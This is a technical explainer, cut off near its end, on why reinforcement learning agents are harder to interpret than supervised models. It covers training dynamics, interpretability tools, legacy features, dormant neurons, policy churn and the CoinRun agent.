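# Why reinforcement learning agents are harder to interpret than supervised models

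## What differs between a supervised model and an agent, and what does "harder to interpret" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its action also affects which situation comes next. Agents play Go and Atari games, steer robots and, more recently, work through mathematics problems in text. In almost all modern agents, the action is chosen by a neural network, a large collection of learned numbers (weights) that nobody can read like source code.

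Interpretability researchers try to find out what such a network computes, but they developed their methods mostly on other kinds of model. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of work on the internal mechanisms of networks has dealt with convolutional networks for images and with BERT and GPT text models. None of these three families consists of game-playing agents, and in their basic form all three learn from a fixed collection of images or text.

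### Two kinds of training

A supervised model learns from pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input and the correct answer for it. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average error small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how far an output is from the correct answer. For an image classifier, $x_{17}$ might be a photograph and $y_{17}$ the label "cat". The photographs and labels stay the same throughout training, and a wrong answer on photograph 17 has no effect on photograph 18. After training, the developers test the classifier on photographs they kept aside, and anyone can check a claim about it by running the same photographs again. A language model's initial training works the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the correct answer.

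The standard formalism for an agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, a distribution $d_0$ of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of open problems, gives the example of an agent that manages Type 1 diabetes. The state contains the patient's diet, exercise and weight; the action is a dose of insulin; and the reward is positive while blood sugar stays in a healthy range. The dose at noon changes the patient's blood sugar at one o'clock, which changes the state in which the agent must choose the next dose.

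The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. (Often the agent sees only part of the state, and then the policy works from whatever it has observed.) What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after the next one counts for about 37% as much. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Agents are not given these quantities, so many learn an estimate of them, and people usually call this learned estimate the agent's value function.

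Training an agent then means

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[G_0\big]$$

and the difference from the classifier sits in the subscript. In the supervised objective $\theta$ occurs only inside the loss, and the list of photographs would be the same for any $\theta$. In the agent's objective $\theta$ also determines which states the average runs over. Each policy has its own state distribution $d^\pi(s)$, meaning how often each state comes up while that policy is acting.

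Suppose a game agent learns to jump over the first pit in a level. Its training data then start to include the part of the level beyond the pit, which it had never seen, and the states before the pit become more valuable. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) lists both effects among the reasons agents are hard to debug. It adds that an agent's loss may not track its performance, whereas in supervised training the loss normally falls as the model improves.

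The agent also doesn't receive the correct action for each state. A reward of −1 at the end of a lost chess game shows that something went wrong in the previous forty moves, but not which moves were mistakes.

A test set is also harder to define for an agent. A researcher can record ten thousand states from an agent's rollouts (a rollout is one run from a start state to an end) and reuse them, but those states come from one policy. If the policy changes, even because the researcher switches off a single neuron to see what it does, the agent may reach states that the recording lacks. An agent acts in a closed loop, which means that its outputs change its later inputs. A researcher can still study its network in an open loop, where the inputs are fixed in advance, by feeding it stored states without carrying out the actions it chooses.

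### Training methods by their distance from supervised learning

Some forms of agent training are much closer to supervised learning than others. Textbooks tend to sort the methods by what the agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), for example, has separate chapters on value-based, policy-based and model-based methods. The sources of the training inputs and targets matter more for interpreting the trained network.

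The simplest form of imitation learning is supervised learning on recorded behavior. Developers collect states and the actions that a human or another program took in them, then train the network to give those actions high probability, using the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The states and actions stay fixed during training. Once the trained network starts to act, its actions affect which states it sees next, so a small error can lead it into a state that is not in the recordings.

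AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned from games against itself. At every position a tree search tries out many continuations, guided by the network, and returns a probability for each move that is usually better than the network's own first guess. Training then pulls the network's move probabilities $p_\theta$ towards the search's probabilities $p_{\text{search}}$, and its value estimate $v_\theta$ towards the final result $z$ of the game:

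$$\ell = (z - v_\theta)^2 - \sum_a p_{\text{search}}(a)\, \log p_\theta(a)$$

Any single update looks like ordinary classification with soft labels. Training as a whole differs because the positions come from the network's own games and the labels improve as the network does.

Actor-critic methods have no target action. The network has two outputs, a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), which often share most of their layers. After a batch of rollouts, the algorithm computes an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each action taken, which is roughly how much better the outcome was than the critic had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The most widely used version, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, then discards the batch and collects a new one with the changed policy.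 The same action in the same state can become more likely after one batch and less likely after the next, because the critic's prediction has changed or because the agent now acts differently in later steps.

Q-learning goes further still, since its targets contain the network's own output. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training pulls $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards

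$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s', a')$$

where $\theta^-$ is a slightly older copy of the weights. Take a step with no reward, a discount of 0.9 and a best estimate of 10 in the next state. The target is 9. If later training revises that 10 down to 4, the same recorded step has a target of 3.6, though nothing in the game has changed. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, calls learning from such a moving approximator the central difficulty of the deep version of the method. The two standard remedies are the older copy $\theta^-$, which slows the target down, and a memory of past steps from which training samples at random, so that the data look a little more like a fixed dataset.

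Language models do not fit at any one point. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward comes from an automatic check of the answer or from a model of human preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that, in the second case, the reward is learned in a separate process from the policy. The update rule is often PPO or a relative of it, so the training signal is as far from supervised learning as a game agent's. But the network has already learned a great deal from fixed text before this stage, and developers often add a penalty for drifting from that starting point.

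### Features, and the tools for finding them

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which we can treat as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. A feature is a property of the input or situation that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of these vectors. The further $x$ extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. For example, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, some activations mark the squares from which the agent will later push a box in a particular direction.

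Individual neurons usually don't stand for single features, which makes a network harder to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more features than it has neurons if each feature is rarely active, but single neurons then respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron in a platform-game agent might respond to coins in one part of the screen and to a speed display in another.

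A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled concept from a network's activations. The most common kind computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ of the activations $x$ and turns it into a probability; researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a slightly more complex probe on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. In positions where the network finds a single best line, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from the activations on one board. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, since probes detect correlations and not causes, as Sharkey and colleagues warn.

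Probes need a list of concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *SAEPO* (2026), which uses such dictionaries during reinforcement learning on language models, it computes

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

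and training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(f)$. The code $f$ has many more entries than $x$. The term $\mathcal{S}(f)$, commonly the sum of their absolute values, drives most of them to zero, and the hope is that each surviving entry stands for one feature.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to an agent that sorts pieces into buckets under a rule, and compares the dictionary entries with concepts such as the shape of the selected piece. An entry's score for a concept is its precision, which is the fraction of decisions with that entry active to which the concept applies. The study also trains the sparse code to predict the agent's action scores, which ties the dictionary to what the agent does as well as to what it represents.

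Sparse autoencoders have known faults even on the models they were developed for. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, using a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The dictionary evidently missed much of what GPT-4 computes. A poor dictionary for an agent is therefore not by itself evidence that agents are unusually hard to interpret.

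Finding out what the network uses requires deliberately changing its activations or weights. Such changes are called interventions, and activation patching is a particularly informative one because it copies activations from one run into another. In the chess study, Leela treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a word, so every square has its own activations in each of the 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues took a puzzle with one winning move and made a slightly altered copy, for instance with one piece added or removed. They chose the change so that it disrupted Leela's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network. After running Leela on both boards, they ran it on the original again, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this lowers the probability of the winning move, Leela's choice depended on information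 held in that square's activations.

The surprising square was the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Overwriting it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% to about 37%. This is good evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in these positions, but the team selected them, keeping only the 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not.

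Finally, attribution divides an output among the inputs or neurons that contributed to it. Applied to the value estimate of a platform-game agent, it might credit a visible coin with raising the estimate and a nearby saw blade with lowering it. Saliency maps, which are heat maps over images, are a form of attribution. Rudin and colleagues cite an argument by Atrey and colleagues that, in deep reinforcement learning, these maps should be used for exploration and not as explanations. An explanation can look sensible without matching what the network computes. The degree of this match is called faithfulness, and the critics find it lacking in saliency maps.

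### Three meanings of "harder"

When someone says a game agent is harder to interpret than an image classifier, they may mean that fewer of the agent's features make sense to a person. Researchers can measure this by looking at the inputs that most strongly activate each neuron or dictionary entry, then counting the neurons or entries that get a consistent description. The count may be low because superposition has mixed the features, because they fit no human word, or because the task never required general features.

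"Harder to interpret" may also mean that causal tests are weaker, even when the features are readable. After intervening on a classifier, a researcher can compare its outputs for the same photograph with and without the intervention, and knows the correct label. The same comparison works for a single action by an agent in a single state, but people mostly want to explain a stretch of behaviour, such as how the agent got through a level. Once the intervention changes one action, the runs with and without it pass through different states, so every later difference mixes the effect of the intervention with the effect of being in a different state.

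Jenner and colleagues avoided this by never playing a game out, but they still had to adapt the agent. Leela normally receives earlier positions along with the current one, so they retrained it to use only the current board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which uses the same retrained version, explains that this makes the altered boards simpler to construct.

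A mechanism can also pass its causal test in the positions selected for that test without determining what the network does in other positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the patching on what it calls forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or runs normally but is overridden by something else in the network. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override the look-ahead.

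Agents also take more computation to evaluate. Measuring a classifier on 1,000 photographs takes 1,000 passes through the network. Measuring an agent's success rate over 1,000 rollouts of 500 steps takes half a million passes, plus the work of simulating the game, and comparing twenty interventions takes twenty times as much. Results also vary randomly between training runs, and *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* notes that most experiments need several runs with different random seeds before anyone can draw a conclusion. All the experiments in the chess study, by contrast, took about a day in total on a fast graphics processor, which was possible because they used single positions.

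A system can have some of these properties without the others. An agent could have features that anyone can name, yet every test of it could take a week of simulation. A chess network can be quick to test on puzzles even if most of its activations are unexplained. A claim that agents are "harder" to interpret therefore needs to specify in which respect, and published claims often don't.

### Who has claimed what

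Rudin and colleagues state most directly that interpretability "generally becomes more difficult" in reinforcement learning than in standard supervised learning. They don't test the claim, but they give three reasons for it: actions have long-term consequences, states and actions depend on each other, and agents must collect their own data by exploring. They call a model interpretable if its designers constrain it from the start so that people can follow it, for example a policy in the form of a small decision tree. They describe deep-network policies as typically "essentially impossible to understand or trust". They are therefore largely concerned with the difficulty of building readable agents, whereas researchers who probe and patch are trying to read agents that already exist.

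Neel Nanda, who works on the interpretability of language models, expected researchers to make some progress in reverse-engineering agents but thought it would be even harder than with ordinary networks. Training dynamics worried him most, because whether an action is a good idea depends on which actions the model will take afterwards. He also noted that newcomers have little earlier work to build on, though this is a limitation of the field rather than of agents. But because agents are neural networks, he thought the same kinds of technique ought to work. Nanda warned that reinforcement learning was not his area and called his own views fairly uninformed, so people who cite him as an authority for the claim should include that warning.

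Jacob Hilton and colleagues, who analysed an agent for the platform game CoinRun, wrote that reinforcement learning models pose distinctive challenges for interpretability techniques. They meant this partly as a recommendation, because a model that challenges existing techniques is a good place to test them. More recently, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) stated that explaining an agent's policy as a whole remains a less mature area. This describes the state of the research, and it could be true even if agents were easy to interpret.

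Taufeeque and colleagues come closest to an opposing view. They ask whether people can understand the behaviour of machine-learned agents, and their paper "answers in the affirmative" for their Sokoban agent, which they describe as partially reverse-engineered. Their claim that one agent can be understood does not refute Nanda, who expected some successes and claimed that agents are harder to interpret than ordinary networks. Refuting him would require putting an agent and a comparable supervised model through the same tests and finding the agent no harder to interpret.

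## What does training on its own changing experience leave behind in the network?

Much of the experience that shaped a trained agent no longer exists when a researcher studies its network, whereas the photographs used to train an image classifier are usually still on disk. The agent's weights went through many thousands of updates on states that only its unskilled early versions reached, towards value estimates that later training overturned. If those updates leave traces, some parts of the network may have no present function, which will puzzle a researcher who looks for one.

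### Where the change comes from

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three things that change even when the game stays the same: the states the agent visits, the true values of those states, and the targets for the value estimate, which can move even if the policy doesn't change.

Training targets can change even when the environment and the agent's behaviour stay the same. Imagine a corridor of four squares in which the agent always walks right and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last square. The discount is 0.9 and all value estimates start at zero. In the first round of updates, the last square has a target of 1 and the others have targets of zero. The square before it gets a target of 0.9 in the second round, the next one back gets 0.81 in the third, and the first square gets 0.729 in the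 fourth. The network therefore learns for three rounds that the first square is worthless.

How closely the data follow the current policy depends on the algorithm. PPO's fresh batches follow it closely, while a Q-learning agent's replay memory changes more slowly and includes situations the current agent would no longer get into.

### Temporary changes with lasting effects

Igl and colleagues tested whether a network forgets its early data once the data stop changing. This is awkward to test on an agent, because any change to its training also changes what it explores, so they began with a supervised network and changed its data artificially. They trained an 18-layer image classifier for 2,500 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For the first 1,000 epochs they altered the data in one of three ways, and for the last 1,500 they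 used the full, correct training set.

One network started with a small fraction of the photographs and received more after every epoch, much as an improving agent sees more of its environment. A second started with wrong labels, which the team corrected a few at a time. For the third, the team also corrected the labels gradually, but redrew those still wrong every epoch, so the errors fluctuated. Both kinds of wrong label imitate the mistakes of a critic that is still learning.

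| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Dataset growing to full size | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, but 1,500 epochs of clean data did not remove the extra error on new photographs. The test errors have uncertainties of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, so the effect of the redrawn labels is modest and the other two effects are large. The growing dataset raised the test error by more than half, even though it never contained a wrong label.

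Igl and colleagues explain this with what they call legacy features. When the data change, a network tends to reuse its existing features. If these fit the new training data well enough, there is little pressure to replace them with better ones. Under this hypothesis, early features do harm only if they are relevant but mediocre, since the network would drop useless ones and lose nothing by keeping excellent ones.

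To test this, the team trained networks for 700 epochs on altered data and then for 800 on the correct data. Between the two phases, they measured how useful the early features were by freezing them and fitting only a new last layer to the correct data. Early features good enough for about 30% accuracy did little harm to the final network's performance, while those good enough for about 60% led to a marked drop. Dead neurons are also unlikely to be the main cause, because the networks with the least useful early features finished well.

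The hypothesis also predicts that a network built on mediocre features needs more of them. Igl and colleagues decomposed the last hidden layer's activations on 10,000 test images into independent directions, ordered by how strongly the activations vary along each. Networks with half-useful early features did spread their activations over more directions, so a researcher would have more to explain for the same task. But they measured only the strength of these directions, not whether a person could name any of them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these networks use more features, but doesn't show whether those features are harder to read.

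### Moving the policy into a fresh network

The damaged classifiers still gave good answers on their training data, so Igl and colleagues could use those answers to train a new network. They trained a freshly initialised network for 1,000 epochs on a damaged network's predicted labels for the training photographs, without the true labels. The new network reached the test accuracy of a network whose data had never changed. The flaw was in how the damaged network computed its answers, and training on those answers did not reproduce it.

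Their method for agents, Iterated Relearning or ITER, repeats this during training. The agent learns with PPO for a while. Then a fresh network, the student, learns to match the policy and value estimates of the current one, the teacher, on states that the teacher visits. Leaving out some constants, the student minimises

$$\alpha_\pi\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}\big) + \alpha_V \big(V_{\text{teacher}} - V_{\text{student}}\big)^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$$

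where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The weights $\alpha_\pi$ and $\alpha_V$ shrink to zero during the handover, so the student gradually moves from copying to ordinary reinforcement learning. It then replaces the teacher, and the cycle starts again. In the main experiments the student trained on the same batches as the teacher, which was still learning. The student's data therefore still changed somewhat, but much less than they would for an agent learning from scratch.

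Igl and colleagues tested ITER on Multiroom, where an agent must cross up to four connected rooms in a layout that changes every episode. ITER achieved a higher average return than plain PPO over twelve runs, and its advantage was larger in layouts with more rooms. They also used ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, training on 500 levels per game and testing on new ones. Across six games and 30 runs, ITER had better average test performance than PPO and the previous best method, even though all the agents used weight decay, a standard protection against overfitting. In the game Climber, test performance rose without any gain on the training levels, as the legacy-feature hypothesis predicts. In BigFish both rose, so better learning in general could explain the gain. The team chose games with a large gap between training and test performance, so the average benefit on other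 games may be smaller.

ITER's success is weaker evidence that changing data harms a network than the CIFAR-10 classifier experiment is, because copying can help for other reasons. Igl and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fresh copy of a supervised network beat the original although the data had never changed. One explanation is that a teacher's full set of probabilities is easier to learn from than bare labels. Igl and colleagues avoided this effect in the CIFAR-10 experiment by copying only the top label, but ITER copies the full probabilities.

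Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, write that the explanation by stationary targets "lacks a solid theoretical justification", and point to other influences, including the variety of states used for copying. They prove that, under some assumptions, averaging several copies and copying on a more diverse set of states improve a guarantee on test performance. In their experiments, such an average generalised significantly better than the original agent.

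Recent work gives more support to the idea that early features persist. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) study the same problem, which they call primacy bias, and propose a mechanism. They argue that how readily a network's features change depends on the size of an update relative to the size of the weights, called the effective learning rate. For the optimiser Adam, this is roughly $\eta / \lVert\theta\rVert$, where $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate. If the weights grow to four times their original size, the same nominal rate has a quarter of its original effect, and old features become hard to overwrite. Temporarily raising the effective rate again made features change faster. Lyle and colleagues report better generalisation in arithmetic tasks, in image classification with a growing dataset and in reinforcement learning.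 If they are right, legacy features result partly from a common way of running the optimiser, and developers could reduce them without giving up reinforcement learning.

### Neurons that fall silent

Changing data can also leave neurons that do nothing. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. A neuron that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient, so its own weights stop changing. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons by its average activation $h_i$, relative to the average for the layer:

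$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

A neuron counts as dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$, only completely silent neurons count. In DQN, a Q-learning agent that uses a deep network to play Atari games, the share of silent neurons rose steadily during training, and neurons that had fallen silent mostly stayed silent.

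To find the cause, Sokar and colleagues also used CIFAR-10. The number of dormant neurons fell during training when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time they reshuffled the labels. They then trained an agent on a fixed dataset of recorded play, so that its inputs no longer depended on its own policy, and dormant neurons still accumulated. The number fell only when they also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, so the moving targets seem to be the main cause. In Igl's experiment, by contrast, the worst damage came from a growing set of inputs with correct labels. Dormant neurons and legacy features therefore probably have different causes, and a method that removes one may not remove the other.

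Completely silent neurons pose little problem for interpretation. They contribute nothing in the states tested, and when Sokar and colleagues removed them during training, the agent's performance did not suffer. Higher thresholds for dormancy are riskier. Suppose the average activation in a layer is 1, and one neuron responds only to a rare emergency, with an activation of 10 in 0.5% of states and zero elsewhere. Its score is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues used in most of their performance tests. A researcher who skipped every "dormant" neuron would miss it, even though the agent's survival might depend on it.

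Dormant neurons attracted attention mainly because they accompany loss of plasticity, which is a loss of the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image network on a long series of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model or worse. They also used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" robot to walk. With floor friction held constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, and most of the network's neurons had gone dormant.

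Dormancy and loss of plasticity therefore occur in supervised networks too, if experimenters change the data often enough. The ant differs because its own learning changed the data while its task stayed the same, and a standard algorithm at standard settings broke down.

Networks may keep more of their ability to learn when their experience changes gradually. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with random labels, which changed with each task. When the labels changed suddenly, training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. When the old labels were blended into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. It is unclear how far this result applies to agents. An improving agent's experience often changes gradually, so the standard experiments may exaggerate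 the danger. But Liu and Mou tested no agents, and the performance of Dohare's ant collapsed even though the floor under it never changed suddenly.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that the dormancy score misjudges neurons in newer agent networks. In networks with several branches, the activation after the branches merge doesn't show what each neuron contributed, and normalisation layers rescale activations in ways that hide differences between neurons. They replace the activation in the score with the size of the gradient each neuron receives. In a task where a simulated dog learns to walk, the older measure missed neurons that could no longer learn and caused others that still could to be reset.

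The new measure identifies neurons that have stopped learning, but an interpretability researcher can't assume these neurons are unimportant, because the network may still depend on them. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) likewise reports that, in teams of agents, a measure of "stagnant" neurons indicates loss of plasticity better than dormancy does. Dormancy is also no longer treated as the whole explanation for that loss. *SingularClip* (2026) lists it as one of three mechanisms, along with conflicts between old and new gradients and a decline in the effective learning rate. According to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), existing remedies mostly don't explain why plasticity is lost.

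### How quickly the preferred action changes

The networks of Q-learning agents also change much faster during training than most specialists expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the action with the highest estimated value before and after a single update. This preferred action changed in about 9% of states in a version of DQN playing Atari games, and in about 6% in R2D2, a larger agent with memory. More than 50 practitioners had estimated how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and their median answer was 1,000. At the measured rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action in the average state about a million times. A classifier of handwritten digits, by comparison, changed its answer for the average image about ten times over its whole training.

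Most changes in the agent's preferred action don't seem to be improvements. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update.

Schaul and colleagues found that the churn continues even without changing data. It persisted when they continued training a partly trained agent on data from a fixed policy, and still persisted when they then replaced the self-referential targets with returns the agent had actually obtained. It dropped sharply when they trained only a linear function on top of frozen layers. The most likely cause is therefore deep learning with noisy updates, in which a change made for 32 sampled steps also changes the network's outputs for many other states. Small differences between action values also contribute, since a tiny error can then swap the best action with the runner-up. *Improving Deep Reinforcement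 Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how these unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy amplify each other.

So an explanation of why a Q-learning agent goes left in some state may hold for one saved copy of the network but not for the copy saved one update later. This is a strong reason to prefer states where one action is clearly best, and to repeat an analysis on a few neighbouring copies before drawing conclusions about the agent. Schaul and colleagues measured only value-based agents, so their figures should not be applied to PPO, which limits the size of each update.

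### Vestigial circuits and the copied network

Nanda has suggested that reinforcement learning leaves "vestigial organs" in a network. These are circuits (groups of connected neurons that carry out a computation) that helped the agent early in training but have since become obsolete. For example, a game agent might first learn to flee from every moving object and later learn to tell enemies from coins. Some of the circuits for fleeing could remain in the network without affecting what the agent does, and a researcher could spend weeks studying them.

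The findings on legacy features and dormant neurons don't quite show what Nanda described. Legacy features are old but still in use, which is why they harm performance on new inputs. Dormant neurons are out of use, but Sokar and colleagues did not show that they had ever been useful, and a silent neuron is easy to recognise and ignore. A troublesome vestigial circuit would still be active and respond to something recognisable, but would make no difference to the agent's behaviour.

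Nanda also proposed a test in which researchers train a second network to reproduce a trained agent's outputs, work out how that network operates, and then look for the same circuits in the original. He guessed that the main circuits would be similar and that the copy would lack the vestigial ones, making it easier to interpret. The copy could also be smaller.

The conjecture is plausible, but nobody appears to have published this test. Igl and colleagues carried out the copying step many times, as did Weltevrede and colleagues, but both were interested in how well the copies performed. Neither group compared a copy's circuits with those of its original.

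A copy can match the agent on the states used for copying and differ elsewhere, which complicates the test. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) describes this problem for a robot that plays air hockey. The student networks first learned from 20,000 episodes played by the teacher, about 713,000 steps. Once a student controls the robot, its small errors can lead to positions that the teacher's episodes don't contain. The students therefore played another 20,000 episodes per type of network, with the teacher supplying the action it would have chosen at each step, and trained on both sets together. Without a similar step, a circuit may be missing from the copy only because the states used for copying didn't require it. The emergency neuron from the earlier example would look vestigial on this test if no emergency occurred in the data.

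Two networks with the same architecture and data but different starting weights can solve a task in different ways, so a difference between an agent and its copy is weak evidence of a leftover on its own. To make a convincing case, researchers would need to train several copies and look for parts of the agent that none of them has. They would also need to make the same comparison for a supervised network, to see whether agents have more leftovers. They could then test each suspected leftover by switching off the circuit in both an early version of the agent and the final one. If the early agent gets worse and the final one does not, even in rare states, the circuit can be called "vestigial".

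### Comparing checkpoints without being misled

That last step requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Researchers use them to find out when a feature appears, which is easy to get wrong with agents.

Suppose a direction in the network's activations serves as a detector for enemies. It is right 95% of the time when the enemy is near and 60% of the time when it is far away. Early in training, 20% of the enemies that the agent meets are near. If $p$ is the share of near enemies, the measured accuracy is

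$$0.95\,p + 0.60\,(1 - p)$$

which gives $0.19 + 0.48 = 67\%$. Later the agent has learned to approach enemies, and 80% of them are near. The accuracy is now $0.76 + 0.12 = 88\%$. A graph of accuracy over training would show a steep rise, and a reader would conclude that the network had learned to recognise enemies better. In fact the detector is exactly as good as before at either distance, and the agent has merely moved to where the task is easier. The error can also go the other way, and hide a real improvement if the agent moves into harder situations.

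Counts of dormant neurons have the same problem, because the dormancy score averages over an input distribution $D$. If $D$ consists of the states the current agent visits, a neuron that responds to pits will become dormant when the agent stops going near pits, even if no weight has changed. Measures of policy change also have this problem. Schaul and colleagues note that the states encountered during training are a reasonable choice for their average but shift as training proceeds, and they mention a fixed policy's states as an alternative.

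The remedy is to collect one set of reference states and run every checkpoint on it. Lyle and colleagues do this when they measure how fast features change. They feed the same $n$ inputs $\mathbf{X}$ to the network at two times and compare the matrices

$$C_t(\mathbf{X}) = \frac{f_t(\mathbf{X})\, f_t(\mathbf{X})^{\top}}{\lVert f_t(\mathbf{X}) \rVert^2}$$

in which $f_t(\mathbf{X})$ holds a layer's activations at time $t$, one row per input. Each entry of $C_t$ shows how similarly the layer treats two of the inputs. If the matrix changes, the network has changed, because the inputs have not. The measure also ignores rotations of the activations, so it does not report a change when the same information merely moves to other neurons.

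The reference states should come from early, middle and late versions of the agent, plus some deliberately chosen rare situations. States from the final agent alone would favour late checkpoints, because early ones never trained on such states. Reporting accuracy separately for near and far enemies also helps, since a single average depends on the mix of the two. If the researcher trains a new probe for each checkpoint, every probe must use the same training examples, or differences between probes will look like differences between networks.

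Even with fixed reference states, early checkpoints remain difficult to interpret. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured six properties of agents' features, such as sparsity and redundancy, in more than 25,000 combinations of agent and task. Their first results showed little consistency, which they traced to agents that had not trained well enough. Early checkpoints are, by definition, poorly trained agents. For Q-learning agents, churn adds more noise. Comparing two checkpoints one update apart gives a baseline for how much a measurement varies through noise, and a claim that a feature emerged between two distant checkpoints needs a difference well above that baseline.

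## Why do some agents have almost no readable features?

Researchers may find almost no readable features even in a well-trained final checkpoint. The best-known explanation concerns the agent's environment more than its training algorithm. An agent that can succeed by memorising a small world doesn't need general concepts such as "enemy" or "ledge", so its network may never form them. Hilton and colleagues proposed this in 2020 after studying their CoinRun agent.

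### The CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past moving enemies, buzzsaws and lava to collect a coin at the far end of the level. The game generates each level at random from the same set of parts. The agent sees one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time, with the character always in the centre. Two squares in the top left corner show the character's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey, so a network without memory can tell how it is moving.

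Hilton and colleagues trained a convolutional network on this game with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Such a network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. Their network had five convolutional layers followed by some ordinary layers, and it output action probabilities and a value estimate. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, slightly discounted for the time this takes. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

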